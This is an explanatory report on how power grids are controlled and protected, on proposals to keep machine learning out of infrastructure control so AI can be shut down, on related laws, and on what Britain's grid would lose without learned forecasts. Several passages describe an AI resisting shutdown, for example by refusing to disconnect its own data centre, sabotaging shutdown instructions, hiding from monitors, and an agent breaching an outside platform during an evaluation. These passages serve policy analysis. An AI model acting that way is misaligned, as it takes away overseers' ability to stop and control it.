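# Reliability costs of keeping AI out of infrastructure control and protection

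## How infrastructure is controlled, protected and shut down

Power grids, water works, refineries and railways run on automation. Instruments measure a physical process, a device or a person decides what should change, and a command adjusts a valve, breaker or generator. Operational technology (OT) is the hardware and software that does this. Most of it follows rules that engineers wrote in advance, but a growing part relies on machine learning (ML), which derives a model's behaviour from data. Some proposals in AI policy would bar ML from the systems that control and protect infrastructure, so that society could still shut AI down in an emergency. In these proposals, "AI" means ML systems, including language models and the agents built on them. How much such a rule would reduce reliability depends on which functions use ML today and how well each would run without it.

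The Texas grid is a good example because it is nearly self-contained. It has its own frequency, and only direct-current links join it to its neighbours. The Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT) operates the grid, while other companies own the lines and plants. According to ERCOT's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025), it manages 90% of the state's electric load, for more than 27 million customers, with about 1,250 generating units and 142.6 gigawatts (GW) of capacity. The work of running the grid is divided according to how much time there is to act.

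| Function | Time available | Measurements | What decides | Command |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting and scheduling | A week to an hour | Weather, past demand, plant availability | Forecast models and an optimisation program | Which plants start, how much spare capacity to hold |
| Supervisory control | Minutes | Power flows, voltages, breaker positions | A dispatch program and human operators | Output targets, line switching |
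| Automatic control | Seconds | Frequency, voltage | Governors, regulators, a central controller | Small changes in output |
| Fault protection | Less than a tenth of a second | Current and voltage at one line or machine | A relay | Open the breaker |
| Emergency shutdown | A fraction of a second to minutes | Frequency on the grid; pressure or temperature in a plant | Relays, shutdown controllers, operators | Disconnect customers, stop the plant |

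### Forecasting, dispatch and frequency control

ERCOT forecasts demand, wind and solar output for each hour of the next day, and plant owners submit offers that state their prices and their plants' physical limits. An optimisation program then selects the cheapest combination of plants that meets demand without overloading a line. ERCOT has to make this selection early because a large steam plant can take many hours to start. It also buys reserve, which is generating or storage capacity that owners hold ready to cover forecast errors and sudden failures. With a better forecast, ERCOT can buy less reserve at the same risk of a shortage.

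During the day, instruments at substations and plants send readings to the control room every few seconds. Some readings are missing or wrong, so a program called a state estimator calculates the set of voltages that best fits the readings as a whole. Another program uses that result to simulate the loss of each major line and generator in turn and find which losses would overload other equipment. Every five minutes, the dispatch program calculates a new output target for each plant. Operators supervise this process and intervene where the software has no authority or the data look wrong. They can order a plant to start or instruct a transmission company to open or close a line. The transmission company's control room then sends the command to the breaker.

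Nobody can balance the grid by hand from one second to the next. The large generators in Texas turn in step, at a speed that corresponds to 60 hertz (Hz). When a plant fails, the remaining machines supply the missing energy from their own rotation and slow down. The initial rate of fall in frequency is f₀ΔP/2E, where f₀ is 60 Hz, ΔP is the lost power and E is the kinetic energy of all the rotating machines. If Texas lost 2.75 GW, roughly the output of the two reactors at the South Texas Project, when E was 200 gigawatt-seconds, frequency would start to fall at about 0.41 Hz per second. With no response, it would reach 59.3 Hz, where relays start to disconnect customers, in about 1.7 seconds.

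Governors on the turbines and similar controls on batteries prevent this. A governor measures frequency at its own plant and changes output in proportion to the error. At the usual setting, known as 5% droop, a 5% fall in frequency (3 Hz) would call for an increase equal to the plant's full rated output, so a fall of 0.1 Hz calls for about 3.3% of it. Governors stop the fall but do not bring frequency back to 60 Hz. ERCOT's central controller does that by sending small corrections every four seconds to plants that sell the service. A separate regulator at each generator controls voltage by measuring it at the terminals and adjusting the current in the rotor until the voltage matches the target.

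Forecasts, dispatch and these fast loops are all part of the control path, the chain from measurement to decision to command that keeps the process running as intended.

### Relays and emergency shutdown

A short circuit on a transmission line can damage equipment and push generators out of step within a fraction of a second. A protective relay at the end of the line measures current and voltage, compares the readings with its settings, and opens the breaker if the readings indicate a fault.

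One common type, the distance relay, divides voltage by current to obtain an impedance. On a 345-kilovolt line about 65 miles long, with an impedance of 40 ohms, the relay calculates about 200 ohms in normal service at 1,000 amperes. A short circuit halfway along the line lowers the result to about 20 ohms. A relay set to trip immediately below 32 ohms, which covers the nearest 80% of the line, then trips. The calculation takes roughly one cycle of the current, a sixtieth of a second, and the breaker needs two or three more cycles to open. The breaker clears the fault 50 to 70 milliseconds after it starts, without a message from ERCOT's control room.

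Emergency shutdown on a grid, which has no single off switch, means cutting off some customers or plants to save the rest. This method came close to failing in Texas early on 15 February 2021. Generators failed in a severe winter storm, and frequency fell to 59.302 Hz, which was 0.002 Hz above the level at which relays would have begun cutting off customers automatically. The grid operator, ERCOT, ordered transmission companies to cut off customers, and frequency began to rise. It had been below 59.4 Hz for 4 minutes and 23 seconds by the time it recovered to that level. After nine minutes below 59.4 Hz, protection on many of the remaining generators could have disconnected them too, and the whole grid would probably have collapsed. Crews would then have had to rebuild it from the few plants that can start without outside power.

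Refineries and chemical plants have a similar arrangement. One controller holds pressure and temperature at their targets. A separate emergency shutdown system, with its own sensors, closes the fuel valve or opens a vent when a reading passes a fixed limit. Such a system is an AI-independent shutdown path if it can stop or disconnect the equipment even when every AI system is absent, wrong or hostile.

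### Why engineers separate protection from control

A protection function disconnects or stops equipment when a dangerous condition appears. Engineers usually give it its own sensors, logic, battery and trip circuit, because failures in the control path are among the failures it must detect. A relay that took its readings from the dispatch system would lose them whenever that system failed.

Control continuously trades cost against safety margin, and operators see a bad controller's effect on the plant within minutes. Protection makes one yes-or-no decision and may not need to act for years, so a wrong setting can stay hidden until a fault occurs. Engineers therefore keep protection simple enough to test thoroughly beforehand.

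Engineers judge protection by two measures. Dependability is the probability that protection acts when it should, or P(trip | dangerous condition). Trip security is the probability that it does not act when it should not, or P(no trip | no dangerous condition). Engineers often shorten "trip security" to "security", but it is unrelated to cybersecurity.

On 7 April 2015 a lightning arrester on a 230-kilovolt line in southern Maryland failed and caused a short circuit. In a failure of dependability, two separate defects in the protection at a nearby substation left the breakers closed, and the fault lasted 58 seconds. Voltage sagged across the Washington, D.C., area, about 530 megawatts (MW) of customer demand dropped off the system, and generators at two power plants disconnected.

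Texas had a large failure of trip security on 4 June 2022. A fault occurred at a power plant near Odessa, and relays cleared it normally within a few cycles. Solar farms in the region should have kept running, but protection inside many of their inverters, the electronics that connect solar panels to the grid, reacted to the disturbance. About 1,700 MW of healthy solar generation was lost.

Engineers can often reduce missed faults by accepting more false trips, or the reverse. Suppose that a relay misses 1% of faults and trips falsely in 1% of the disturbances that require no action, and that relays fail independently. If either of two relays can open the breaker, missed faults drop to 0.01% but false trips rise to 1.99%. If both must agree, missed faults rise to 1.99% and false trips drop to 0.01%. A majority vote among three relays reduces both errors to about 0.03%. On important transmission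 lines, engineers commonly let either of two relays trip, because neighbouring lines can usually carry the load of a line that opens unnecessarily, while an uncleared fault can wreck equipment. Two-out-of-three voting is common in process plants, where every false shutdown is expensive. These error rates no longer hold when one cause disables several safeguards at once, which is called common-cause failure.

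### Fixed logic, statistics and machine learning

Conventional relays, governors and the dispatch program all run on fixed logic, meaning automation whose rules and thresholds engineers wrote and tested in advance. Fixed logic can be very complex. The state estimator solves thousands of equations on fresh data, and the dispatch program searches a huge number of possible schedules, but neither learns from past results.

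An engineer chose 32 ohms for the distance relay and can explain the choice, whereas a training procedure sets the numbers inside a neural network by adjusting them until the outputs match past examples. Once trained, the network can be as repeatable as a relay, giving the same output every time for the same input, but it is much harder to check. An engineer can test a threshold just above and just below its value. A trained model may have thousands of inputs, so engineers test it mainly on samples. Good results on those samples are weaker evidence once conditions depart from the training data, a problem known as distribution shift.

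The boundary between AI and ordinary statistics is unclear for simple models. ERCOT classes linear regression as ML, giving the example of a straight line that predicts demand from temperature and time of day. Utilities were fitting such lines long before anyone sold them as AI. A single product can also combine both kinds of method. ERCOT's tool for detecting anomalies in market prices, still in development in August 2025, uses neural networks and other learned models alongside two textbook statistical tests for outliers. It is meant to improve on a slow, error-prone rule-based tool, with which some problems could go undetected for more than six months. A vendor could fairly market the new tool as AI, although parts of it are ordinary statistics. Other products marketed as AI contain only hand-written rules.

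Legal definitions can be wider still. In September 2026, New York's utility regulator defined an AI system as a machine-based system that can make predictions, recommendations or decisions for human-defined objectives and thereby influence real or virtual environments, according to Utility Dive's *AI in the Power Sector*. Read literally, this definition covers ERCOT's dispatch program, which contains no ML, and arguably even a relay. Counting or banning AI in infrastructure therefore requires a narrower definition.

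### Where operators use machine learning now

The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which sets reliability standards for the grid, published a white paper on AI and machine learning (ML) in November 2024 that included a survey with 47 responses. Respondents used ML mostly to forecast load and renewable output. Few used it to predict instability or to decide on switching. The sample was small, and practice may have changed in the two years since.

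ERCOT's list from August 2025 fits the same pattern. ERCOT had built two machine-learning tools for real-time use. One predicts how much energy Texas's batteries hold, and the other predicts the demand of large flexible loads, which are industrial-scale customers that can change their consumption quickly. Both tools update every hour and forecast the next two hours in five-minute steps, and the next day and week in hourly steps. ERCOT averages the results of seven kinds of model, most of them built from decision trees, and uses a neural network for an additional forecast in some extreme weather. Staff use the forecasts to identify and analyse market problems, and the tools do not control generators themselves.

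The uses ERCOT listed as possible come closer to control. ML might trace the source of grid oscillations, correct estimates of the grid's inertia, or speed up the calculation of secure power flows so that operators could study more cases in real time. ERCOT also proposed that language models could recommend emergency actions such as load shedding (deliberately disconnecting customers), but warned that the models' probabilistic nature limits their reliability in critical applications. It called its assessments preliminary. It said adoption has been slow because experts find the models hard to interpret, much of the data is incomplete or scattered, few staff have ML training, and NERC's cybersecurity standards restrict cloud computing. Security agencies have since issued guidance on AI in OT.

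International work points to the same kinds of assistance. *The impact of the growing use of machine learning/Artificial Intelligence*, from CIGRE, the international association of power-system engineers, drew on a survey of 109 participants, including 58 system operators, across 26 countries in late 2022 and early 2023. Its working group chose five applications for their maturity and the industry's interest: renewable forecasting, assessing whether the grid could survive a disturbance, alarm management, visual inspection and congestion management. Each fits into an operator's workflow without replacing the operator.

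More recent counts cover companies and give little detail on individual control functions. L.E.K. Consulting's *AI Breaks Out* reports that 62% of surveyed utilities use AI for demand forecasting, 53% for predictive maintenance and asset monitoring, and 48% for customer service. A company with a small trial may count the same as one whose operators depend on the tool every hour. In April 2026 the consultancy Deloitte surveyed executives from 60 investor-owned utilities in the United States. The most mature uses, according to T&D World's *Deloitte*, were asset inspection, condition monitoring, early fault detection and outage management. "Early fault detection" here probably means finding equipment that is about to fail, which leaves engineers days or weeks to act, whereas a relay has to clear a short circuit in milliseconds. Verdantix's *Market Insight* describes adoption of AI for real-time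 autonomous control as still limited, and cites security, regulatory and operational risks.

An official inventory may soon give a better answer for New York. On 17 September 2026 the state's Public Service Commission ordered electric, gas and water utilities to list every use of AI in their operations within 60 days and to disclose the policies that govern it. Utilities must then report twice a year and state whether they are using classical ML or generative AI, according to The News International's *New York now requires utilities to report their AI use* (2026). The commission's concerns included hallucinations, configuration errors, cyberattacks and what it called "functional brittleness". The examples it already had were modest, and none of them opens a breaker. Utility Dive describes models that predict outages and electricity use, a system that helps National Grid find capacity for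 large new customers, and software the New York Power Authority uses to analyse drone data and manage vegetation near its equipment.

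## What a ban on AI would cover, and why it is proposed

New York has only asked its utilities to list their uses of AI. A ban would have to state which uses must stop, and its effect on reliability would depend mainly on that choice. A ban limited to relays and shutdown systems would probably change little in Texas today, but one that also covered forecasts would take away tools that ERCOT updates every hour.

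### Three versions of the rule

Version A bars machine learning from protection and from the entire control path, including the forecasts that feed it. The output of a machine learning model may not influence the equipment, even if a person reviews it first.

Version B bars ML models that can issue a command, meaning an instruction to a particular device, such as to open a breaker or raise a generator's output to 300 MW. It still allows models that only forecast or advise.

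Version C bars ML from protection functions and emergency shutdown. A learned model may run the plant day to day, as long as people can stop the plant without relying on AI.

| Use of ML | Version A: none in control or protection | Version B: no commands | Version C: none in protection or shutdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| A solar forecast that sets reserve | Barred | Allowed | Allowed |
| A model that recommends switching to an operator | Barred | Allowed | Allowed, except for emergency disconnection |
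| A model that chooses relay settings offline | Barred | Allowed if a person loads the settings | Allowed if engineers verify the settings without ML |
| A model that trips a breaker when it detects a fault | Barred | Barred | Barred |

A rule meant to remove every dependence on ML has to cover forecasts, even though a forecasting model sends no instructions to power plants. Suppose a model predicts 20 GW of solar output for tomorrow afternoon, and the grid operator buys reserve according to how far such forecasts usually miss. If the prediction is 3 GW too high, the operator may start too few plants and run short.

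Version A also needs a limit on how far upstream it applies. Solar forecasts start from weather forecasts, and the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts has run a machine-learned weather model alongside its physics-based one since February 2025. A regulator would have to decide whether a grid operator may use that model's forecasts. It would probably also have to exempt simple statistics such as linear regression, because forecasting demand well requires fitting a model to past data.

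Version B allows a model to recommend switching because an operator makes the decision. The operator's review is a real safeguard when there are several minutes to check the proposal against a power-flow study. It would mean little if a model took over dispatch, because a new target every five minutes for each of the roughly 1,250 generating units in Texas comes to about four a second, too many for anybody to review. Putting a fixed rule after the model does not help either, since a relay that trips whenever a neural network's score exceeds 0.9 is in effect controlled by the network.

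Version C is stricter than version B in some cases. Cutting off customers, as ERCOT ordered in February 2021, is a form of emergency shutdown, so a language model that advised operators on how much load to cut would be part of the shutdown. Version C would bar the model, but version B would allow it as advice. The same is true of a learned model that estimates the temperature of a chemical plant's reactor and passes the figure to a conventional shutdown controller.

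Relay settings are the hardest case. Engineers set the distance relay on a 40-ohm line to trip below 32 ohms. If a model had proposed that figure and an engineer had loaded it, the relay would keep working even if every AI system disappeared. But an AI-independent shutdown path must also work when the AI was wrong or hostile. A setting of 10 ohms would leave three-quarters of the line without immediate protection, and engineers might not notice until a fault occurred. An engineer can catch that error by calculating 80% of 40 ohms, and ordinary fault-study software can run similar checks across a network with many relays. Version C therefore permits a model to propose settings if engineers verify them by a method that uses no ML.

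Drone inspection, vegetation management and customer service fall outside all three versions.

### The argument for exclusion

The case for a ban rests on three premises:

1. In an emergency, people may have to switch AI off, perhaps many systems at once.
2. They can do this safely only if power, water and communications keep working.
3. Infrastructure that AI runs may fail when people switch the AI off, or the AI may resist.

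On this argument, society should keep AI out of infrastructure beforehand, because it will be too late to do so during the emergency.

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department issued an export-control directive that led to the shutdown of Anthropic's two most powerful models. The government had concluded that their guardrails were too weak to prevent catastrophic cybersecurity incidents. Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, says the episode proves that Washington had to improvise with a trade rule that was not designed for AI emergencies. In a statement released by Lieu's office, a supporter of his bill adds that no law guarantees that the companies building the most powerful models can shut them down.

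The June directive concerned two models from one company and did not affect decision-tree forecasting models running on grid operators' own computers. The argument has a gap because the AI that people may need to switch off consists mostly of large general-purpose models and agents, while the rule would exclude all ML. Supporters could answer that a real emergency may affect small models too. If officials cut power to data centres, small models hosted there would also stop. If a hostile AI had tampered with other software, operators might not know which models to trust.

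Working infrastructure matters during an AI shutdown because technicians need electricity and phones to find and isolate the AI systems, and hospitals and water works have to keep running in the meantime. Officials who expected a shutdown to cause a blackout would also hesitate to order one, which is a problem for any plan to respond to a loss of control over AI.

The danger that AI fails and the danger that it resists support different rules. A solar forecasting model cannot resist anything, but its sudden absence could leave the grid operator without a good schedule. That danger supports version A, or a tested substitute for each model. An agent with authority over breakers could resist, for example by refusing to disconnect the data centre it runs in. This supports versions B and C, which deny ML the commands or the protection equipment it would need to resist.

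None of the three versions of the rule would keep out an AI that breaks in from elsewhere. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that an autonomous agent built on its models had breached Hugging Face, an open-source AI platform, during an internal evaluation, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill Into House Democratic* (2026). An agent could attack a grid in much the same way even if the grid used no ML, so operators need strong network security under any version.

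The three premises also support a weaker requirement than a ban, which is that infrastructure must be able to run without AI. An operator could meet it by using AI every day and keeping a substitute ready. A ban follows only if such substitutes tend to fail when operators need them, because staff have forgotten how to use them or nobody has tested them. A central question in the dispute is therefore how well reverting to fixed logic works in practice.

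### Laws and guidance on AI in control

No law appears to impose version A. The nearest text was the first draft of a California bill, SB 833, which Senator Jerry McNerney introduced in February 2025. The draft had no enforceable provisions. According to the bill history in CalMatters' *SB 833* (2025), it declared an intent to pass a later law barring AI from drawing up or carrying out plans for critical infrastructure. A ban on drawing up plans could cover a day-ahead schedule or a switching recommendation, though perhaps not a forecast.

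By July 2025 McNerney's bill allowed AI to make plans, as long as a person monitored the system in real time and approved each plan or action before it was carried out. This is close to version B. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 833* (2025), the bill applied only to state agencies, so it would have missed private utilities such as Pacific Gas and Electric. A large exception also let an agency review the system's actions periodically instead if its oversight staff found that prior approval would substantially disrupt the system's operation. Prior approval disrupts fast automatic control the most, so the exception would have applied where operators have the least time to react to a mistake. The Senate had passed an earlier version 37–0, but GovBuddy's *SB 833* (2025) records that an Assembly committee held the bill on 13 August 2026, which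 in practice ended its chances for that session.

CISA and ASD's ACSC, the cybersecurity agencies of the United States and Australia, wrote the most detailed official advice in December 2025 with other American agencies and partners in five more countries. They concluded that AI such as large language models (LLMs) "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in OT, because it may not be reliable enough to make critical decisions independently and can present false information as fact. "Safety" here means physical safety, so for language models the advice amounts to version C.

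The agencies are less concerned about other kinds of ML, such as local controllers that run small, pre-trained models to detect anomalies, balance loads or maintain a known safe state. Version B would bar a model that balanced loads by its own commands, and version C might bar one that kept equipment in a safe state. The agencies accept such models but ask operators to limit active AI control without a human in the loop, and to set performance thresholds below which a process returns to conventional automation or manual control. They warn that staff who rely heavily on AI may lose the manual skills they would then need. All of this advice is voluntary.

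The agencies' terminology would be a poor basis for a ban. The agencies class ladder logic and some safety instrumented systems (emergency shutdown systems in process plants) as AI that does not use ML. A law that banned "AI" in that sense would prohibit the conventional shutdown equipment it was meant to preserve.

Montana came close to requiring a fallback for AI that controls critical infrastructure. As introduced in January 2025, the Montana Legislature's *Right to Compute Act* (2025) would have required any organisation using AI this way to be able to disable that control and "revert to human control within a reasonable amount of time". The organisation would also have had to test a plan for running the facility without AI and review the plan every year. All four uses in the table would have stayed legal, since the bill addressed the danger of failure by requiring organisations to prepare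 for it.

MultiState's *Montana is the First State to Guarantee Computational Freedom* (2025) describes an amendment that removed that duty. The act Montana's governor signed on 16 April 2025 requires only that the operator write a "reasonable" risk management policy after deploying the system. This requirement applies only where AI makes, or is a substantial factor in making, a "consequential decision", which the act does not define. Narrow procedural tasks and preparatory work are exempt, and a solar forecast would probably count as preparation. The summary in LegiScan's *MT SB212* (2025) still refers to "requiring shutdowns of AI controlled critical infrastructure", which could easily mislead someone who has not read the act.

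The rest of the act would make a ban harder to adopt in Montana. It lets government restrict the private use of computing, including ML, only when the restriction is demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. A state regulator that tried to impose version A on private utilities would have to meet this test, unless the legislature changed the law. The original bill listed the ability to shut down AI-controlled infrastructure as an example of a compelling interest, but the final act replaced that example with the risk management policy.

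### Rules for AI in protection

The European Union regulates AI in the area where version C would ban ML. Its AI Act classes AI systems as high-risk if they serve as safety components in the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. The Act's *Recital 55 Classification of high-risk AI systems in critical infrastructure* describes these components as systems that directly protect the infrastructure's physical integrity. The European Commission gives the example of AI that controls fire alarms in a cloud computing centre. Safety components would probably include a model that trips a breaker but not one that forecasts solar power.

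High-risk systems remain legal if they meet the act's requirements, which include risk management, data governance, technical documentation and a conformity assessment, as the Florence School of Regulation's *The AI Act in the electricity sector* explains. For critical infrastructure, an amendment that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed these requirements to 2 December 2027, according to Bayern Innovativ's *EU Postpones AI Regulations for Critical Infrastructure*.

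Functional-safety standards discourage some uses of AI in protection without forbidding them. IEC 61508, the general international standard for electronic safety systems, sorts safety functions into four integrity levels. A function that acts only rarely must have a probability of failure on demand below 1 in 10 at level 1 and below 1 in 1,000 at level 3. The 2010 edition marks AI fault correction as "not recommended" at levels 2 to 4, so engineers who use it should justify the choice to an assessor. That edition contains no specific guidance on a neural network that makes the trip decision itself.

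ISO and IEC, the two main international standards bodies, published a technical report, ISO/IEC TR 5469, in 2024. It discusses AI inside a safety function, conventional safety functions that guard AI-controlled equipment, and the use of AI to design safety functions, which would include choosing relay settings. Technical reports don't set requirements, but the two bodies have since worked on a specification, ISO/IEC TS 22440, that would set them.

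Even without a ban, a learned model may be hard to qualify. Engineers need about 3,000 tests without a failure to show by testing alone, with 95% confidence, that a function fails less than once in 1,000 demands, because 0.999³⁰⁰⁰ is about 0.05. The tests also have to resemble real emergencies, which are rare and varied. If the function uses a fixed threshold, engineers can also inspect its logic.

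Mathematical proof could in principle do the same for a neural network. But the National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) found that researchers were benchmarking verification methods on small image collections, at a scale orders of magnitude below that of the best perception models. This is less of a problem for a learned relay, because a network that reads a few currents and voltages could be much smaller than a perception model, although the report notes that existing methods fail on even some small networks. The report also judged that these methods could not scale up to give meaningful safety guarantees for large general-purpose models, including LLMs. That supports the December 2025 advice to keep language models away from safety decisions, but leaves more room for small, specialised models.

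### The AI Kill Switch Act

Lieu's bill addresses the need to switch AI off, but it regulates AI models and their developers instead of infrastructure. Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced it on 23 July 2026. The *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) would have the Department of Homeland Security require large developers to maintain the technical ability to stop a model from running, cut off its users and shut it down. The department could order any of these steps after a serious incident, such as sabotage of a shutdown instruction, concealment from a monitoring system, or unintended conduct that kills at least 10 people or causes $100 million in economic damage. The Hugging Face breach would probably not have counted, because it began inside a structured test.

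The bill covers AI systems that took more than $100 million worth of computing to develop. It applies to companies that offer such a system to others and earn at least $500 million a year from it. ERCOT's decision trees would fall far below the computing threshold, and a utility that only uses a commercial model would not be covered, so all four uses in the table would remain legal.

A utility that depended on a large commercial model could still lose it at short notice. An appeal by the developer would not suspend a shutdown order, and the developer would have to notify users only "to the extent practicable". When it writes its rules, the department must consider the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure, as well as moving dependent operations to a backup system or an earlier version of the model. The utility would have no duty to keep a backup, so the bill would make AI easier to shut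 down without better preparing infrastructure for a shutdown.

Broadband Breakfast reports that the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee at the end of November 2026. Lieu wants Congress to pass it before the current term ends on 3 January 2027. If it did not pass by then, its supporters would have to reintroduce it.

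## The cost of losing machine-learned forecasts

Only version A of the rule would take machine-learned forecasts away from grid operators, who use machine learning most for forecasting. The best-documented case comes from Britain. Its National Energy System Operator (NESO), which took over from National Grid ESO in October 2024, has published both error figures for its old and new solar forecasts and estimates of how much reserve it could save.

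### How a forecast error becomes a shortage

British power plant owners plan their own output. NESO compares the total with its demand forecast and orders changes where the two do not match. Most British solar panels feed local networks, so NESO treats their output as a reduction in national demand. If it expects 10 GW of solar at one o'clock and clouds limit output to 8 GW, the control room has to meet 2 GW of demand that nobody planned to supply.

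Such an error usually builds up over an hour or more, which gives operators time to call on reserve. But it uses up reserve held for other failures. If NESO holds 3 GW of reserve and the solar error uses 2 GW, the sudden loss of a 1.4 GW power station would leave the grid short. A plant that needs eight hours to start could not help in time, so NESO would have to buy imports, cut exports, lower the voltage to customers and finally disconnect some of them.

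Britain went through part of this list on 23 June 2026, during a heatwave. According to Watt-Logic, an energy consultant's blog that is often critical of NESO, late-afternoon demand was more than 1,500 MW above the day-ahead forecast. That evening frequency fell several times below 49.8 Hz, the lower edge of the normal range around Britain's 50 Hz, and NESO cut exports to the Netherlands and France. It does not appear to have disconnected anyone. The forecast error probably contributed, but NESO revises its forecast during the day without publishing the revisions, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the error remained by evening.

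To decide how much reserve to hold, an operator has to estimate how wrong its plans may be. National Grid ESO's *Probabilistic Machine Learning Solution for Dynamic Reserve Setting* (2023) lists four measurable sources of error: solar forecasts, wind forecasts, demand forecasts, and power plants that fail or change their plans. These errors partly cancel, so one reserve for all four can be smaller than four separate reserves combined. At the time, the company recalculated its reserve requirement only twice a year, when the clocks changed.

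### Solar forecasting in Britain

In September 2021 the operator began a project with Open Climate Fix, a non-profit developer, to forecast solar output a few hours ahead. The older forecasts relied on weather predictions that arrived roughly every six hours, but clouds can change much faster. The new tool, Quartz Solar, combines weather predictions with satellite images and recent solar output. It uses a neural network for forecasts up to six hours ahead, and decision trees that predict the national total directly for forecasts beyond eight hours.

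NESO's *Solar PV Nowcasting* (2026) reports that the operator's existing model, tested on data from 2021, missed national solar output by an average of 650 MW in forecasts up to two hours ahead. The best machine-learned model from the project's first stage missed by 233 MW, and a model from the second stage by 190 MW.

On 6 November 2025 the developer announced that the tool was live in the control room, in Open Climate Fix's *National Energy System Operator adopts AI solar forecasting to save £30m* (2025). Engineers there had already been consulting it daily, on one of the room's large screens, for about two years. The published improvements vary widely because they compare different things:

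| Reported improvement | Who reports it | What it compares |
|---|---|---|
| Average error down 64%, from 650 to 233 MW | NESO | First-stage model against the operator's 2021 model, up to two hours ahead |
| "2.8 times more accurate" | Open Climate Fix | The same result, since 650 ÷ 233 is 2.8 |
| Errors 38% and 39% lower | NESO | Third-stage model against two forecasts NESO was using |
| About 40% more accurate | NESO | A later model against the same two forecasts, up to eight hours ahead |
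| Days with a 1 GW error cut from 23% to 5% | NESO | Quartz against one of those two forecasts |
| Large errors halved | Open Climate Fix | Quartz against NESO's earlier tools |

The developer's announcement gives the factor of 2.8 as the tool's current accuracy, although it comes from a test on 2021 data at the range where satellite images help most. Eight hours ahead, the clouds in the latest image have moved or dissolved, and every forecast relies on much the same weather predictions. The 40% figure is therefore a better guide for an operator planning the rest of the day. pv magazine's *AI powered solar forecasting helps UK grid operator reduce balancing costs* also overstated the claim about halving, reporting that the tool had halved forecasting errors in general, not just large ones.

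The savings are less certain than the forecast errors. Open Climate Fix claims at least £30 million a year. NESO's project report gives "up to" £30 million, from holding as much as 96 MW less reserve in each half-hour. It separately estimates more than £40 million from a better demand forecast, using an old rule of thumb that a 10 MW improvement saves about £20 million a year. Both figures are estimates from models or rules, not measured falls in NESO's bills.

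A ban on machine learning would not necessarily lose the whole improvement, because part of it comes from newer data and more frequent updates, which other methods can also use. Forecasters were using ordinary geometry to track clouds across successive satellite images long before they used neural networks, and they could feed the result into a physical model of solar panels. NESO's published percentages compare Quartz with the forecasts NESO already had, so they are an upper estimate of what machine learning itself contributes.

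### How much reserve a better forecast saves

The effect on reserve is smaller than the effect on solar error, because solar error is only one of the risks that reserve covers. If errors follow a normal distribution centred on zero, the mean absolute error is 0.798 times the standard deviation, so a mean absolute error of 650 MW implies a standard deviation of 815 MW. To avoid a shortage in 99.9% of cases, the operator needs reserve equal to 3.09 standard deviations.

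Demand, wind and plant failures add their own errors. If these have a combined standard deviation of 1,000 MW and are independent of the solar error, the total standard deviation is √(815² + 1,000²) = 1,290 MW.

| | Operator's 2021 model | First-stage learned model |
|---|---|---|
| Mean absolute solar error | 650 MW | 233 MW |
| Standard deviation of solar error | 815 MW | 292 MW |
| Reserve for solar alone | 2,517 MW | 902 MW |
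| Standard deviation with other errors | 1,290 MW | 1,042 MW |
| Total reserve | 3,986 MW | 3,219 MW |

Solar forecast error falls by 64%, but total reserve falls by only 767 MW, or 19%. The operator's actual target is about 99.7% rather than 99.9%, because it accepts a shortfall in one half-hour out of 365. At that looser target, the saving is roughly 680 MW.

Even that is far above NESO's estimate of up to 96 MW. One likely reason is that the calculation uses errors up to two hours ahead, whereas an operator arranges much of its reserve between four hours and a day ahead, when satellite images are of little use. The amount of solar generation also matters, since a better solar forecast saves no reserve at night, when the panels produce nothing.

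Real errors also have fat tails, so very large misses are much more common than a normal distribution predicts. NESO's *Incentives BP3 End-Scheme Report* (2026) gives an average miss of 682 MW for its day-ahead demand forecast in the year to March 2026. Normal errors with that average size would have a standard deviation of 855 MW. On 29 March the forecast missed by 5.5 GW, or 6.4 standard deviations. Normal errors would produce a miss that large once in several hundred thousand years.

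Such misses happen because a year includes both settled days, when almost any forecast does well, and changeable ones. Solar output peaked at 10.8 GW on 28 March, 4.1 GW the next day and 9.5 GW the day after. Reserve has to cover the changeable days, but a model can lower its average error mostly by improving on the settled ones. If the learned model reduced the worst solar errors by 30% instead of 64%, the solar margin in the example would be about 1,760 MW, and the saving in total reserve would fall from 767 MW to about 430 MW.

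Machine learning can also predict when forecasts are likely to be wrong. Evans, Kalair and colleagues (2022), in *Dynamic Reserve Setting*, trained decision trees on data from 2018 to 2021 to recommend more reserve on risky days and less on quiet ones. The existing method recommended too little in 2.66% of half-hours, or about 466 a year. The decision trees did so in 0.43%, or about 75 a year, still above the target of 48. The worst shortfall fell from 4,406 to 1,490 MW. A shortfall in the recommended reserve doesn't always leave the grid short of power, because the control room can often find spare capacity that nobody reserved.

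The comparison is somewhat biased towards the new model, because the two methods defined the error they were trying to cover differently and the researchers drew their training and test days at random from the same years, which is easier than predicting a new year. National Grid ESO reported that its first version of the model recommended about as much reserve as the old method, so the only benefit was fewer shortfalls. By July 2023 an improved version recommended 380 MW less upward reserve, the kind that covers a shortage. Smith Institute's *National Energy System Operator*, the developer's own account, puts the saving at over 300 MW "once implemented into the live environment", so this reduction is also a test result.

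### Wind, demand and weather models

NESO's wind forecasts have recently been more accurate than usual. Its *Incentives July 2026 Report* (2026) gives an average day-ahead error of 3.6% of wind capacity from April to July, against a five-year average of 4.3%. NESO does not say how much of the improvement came from machine learning, and July's winds were also light and steady. For the year to March 2026, the error was 4.58%, slightly below the five-year average of 4.71%.

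NESO traced the three worst days for wind forecasts in both March and July to errors in the wind speed predicted the day before. Small errors in speed matter because a turbine's output rises with roughly the cube of wind speed until it reaches its maximum. In that range, wind 5% stronger than forecast produces about 16% more power than predicted. Better weather forecasts would therefore help on the days that drive the need for reserve.

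The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts reported that its learned model, when it entered service, beat its physics-based one by up to 20% on many measures. The learned model's grid points were about 30 km apart at launch, compared with 9 km for the physics-based model, which limits how well it can place a weather front over a particular wind farm. It also starts each forecast from the physics-based system's estimate of the current weather, so it does not completely replace that system.

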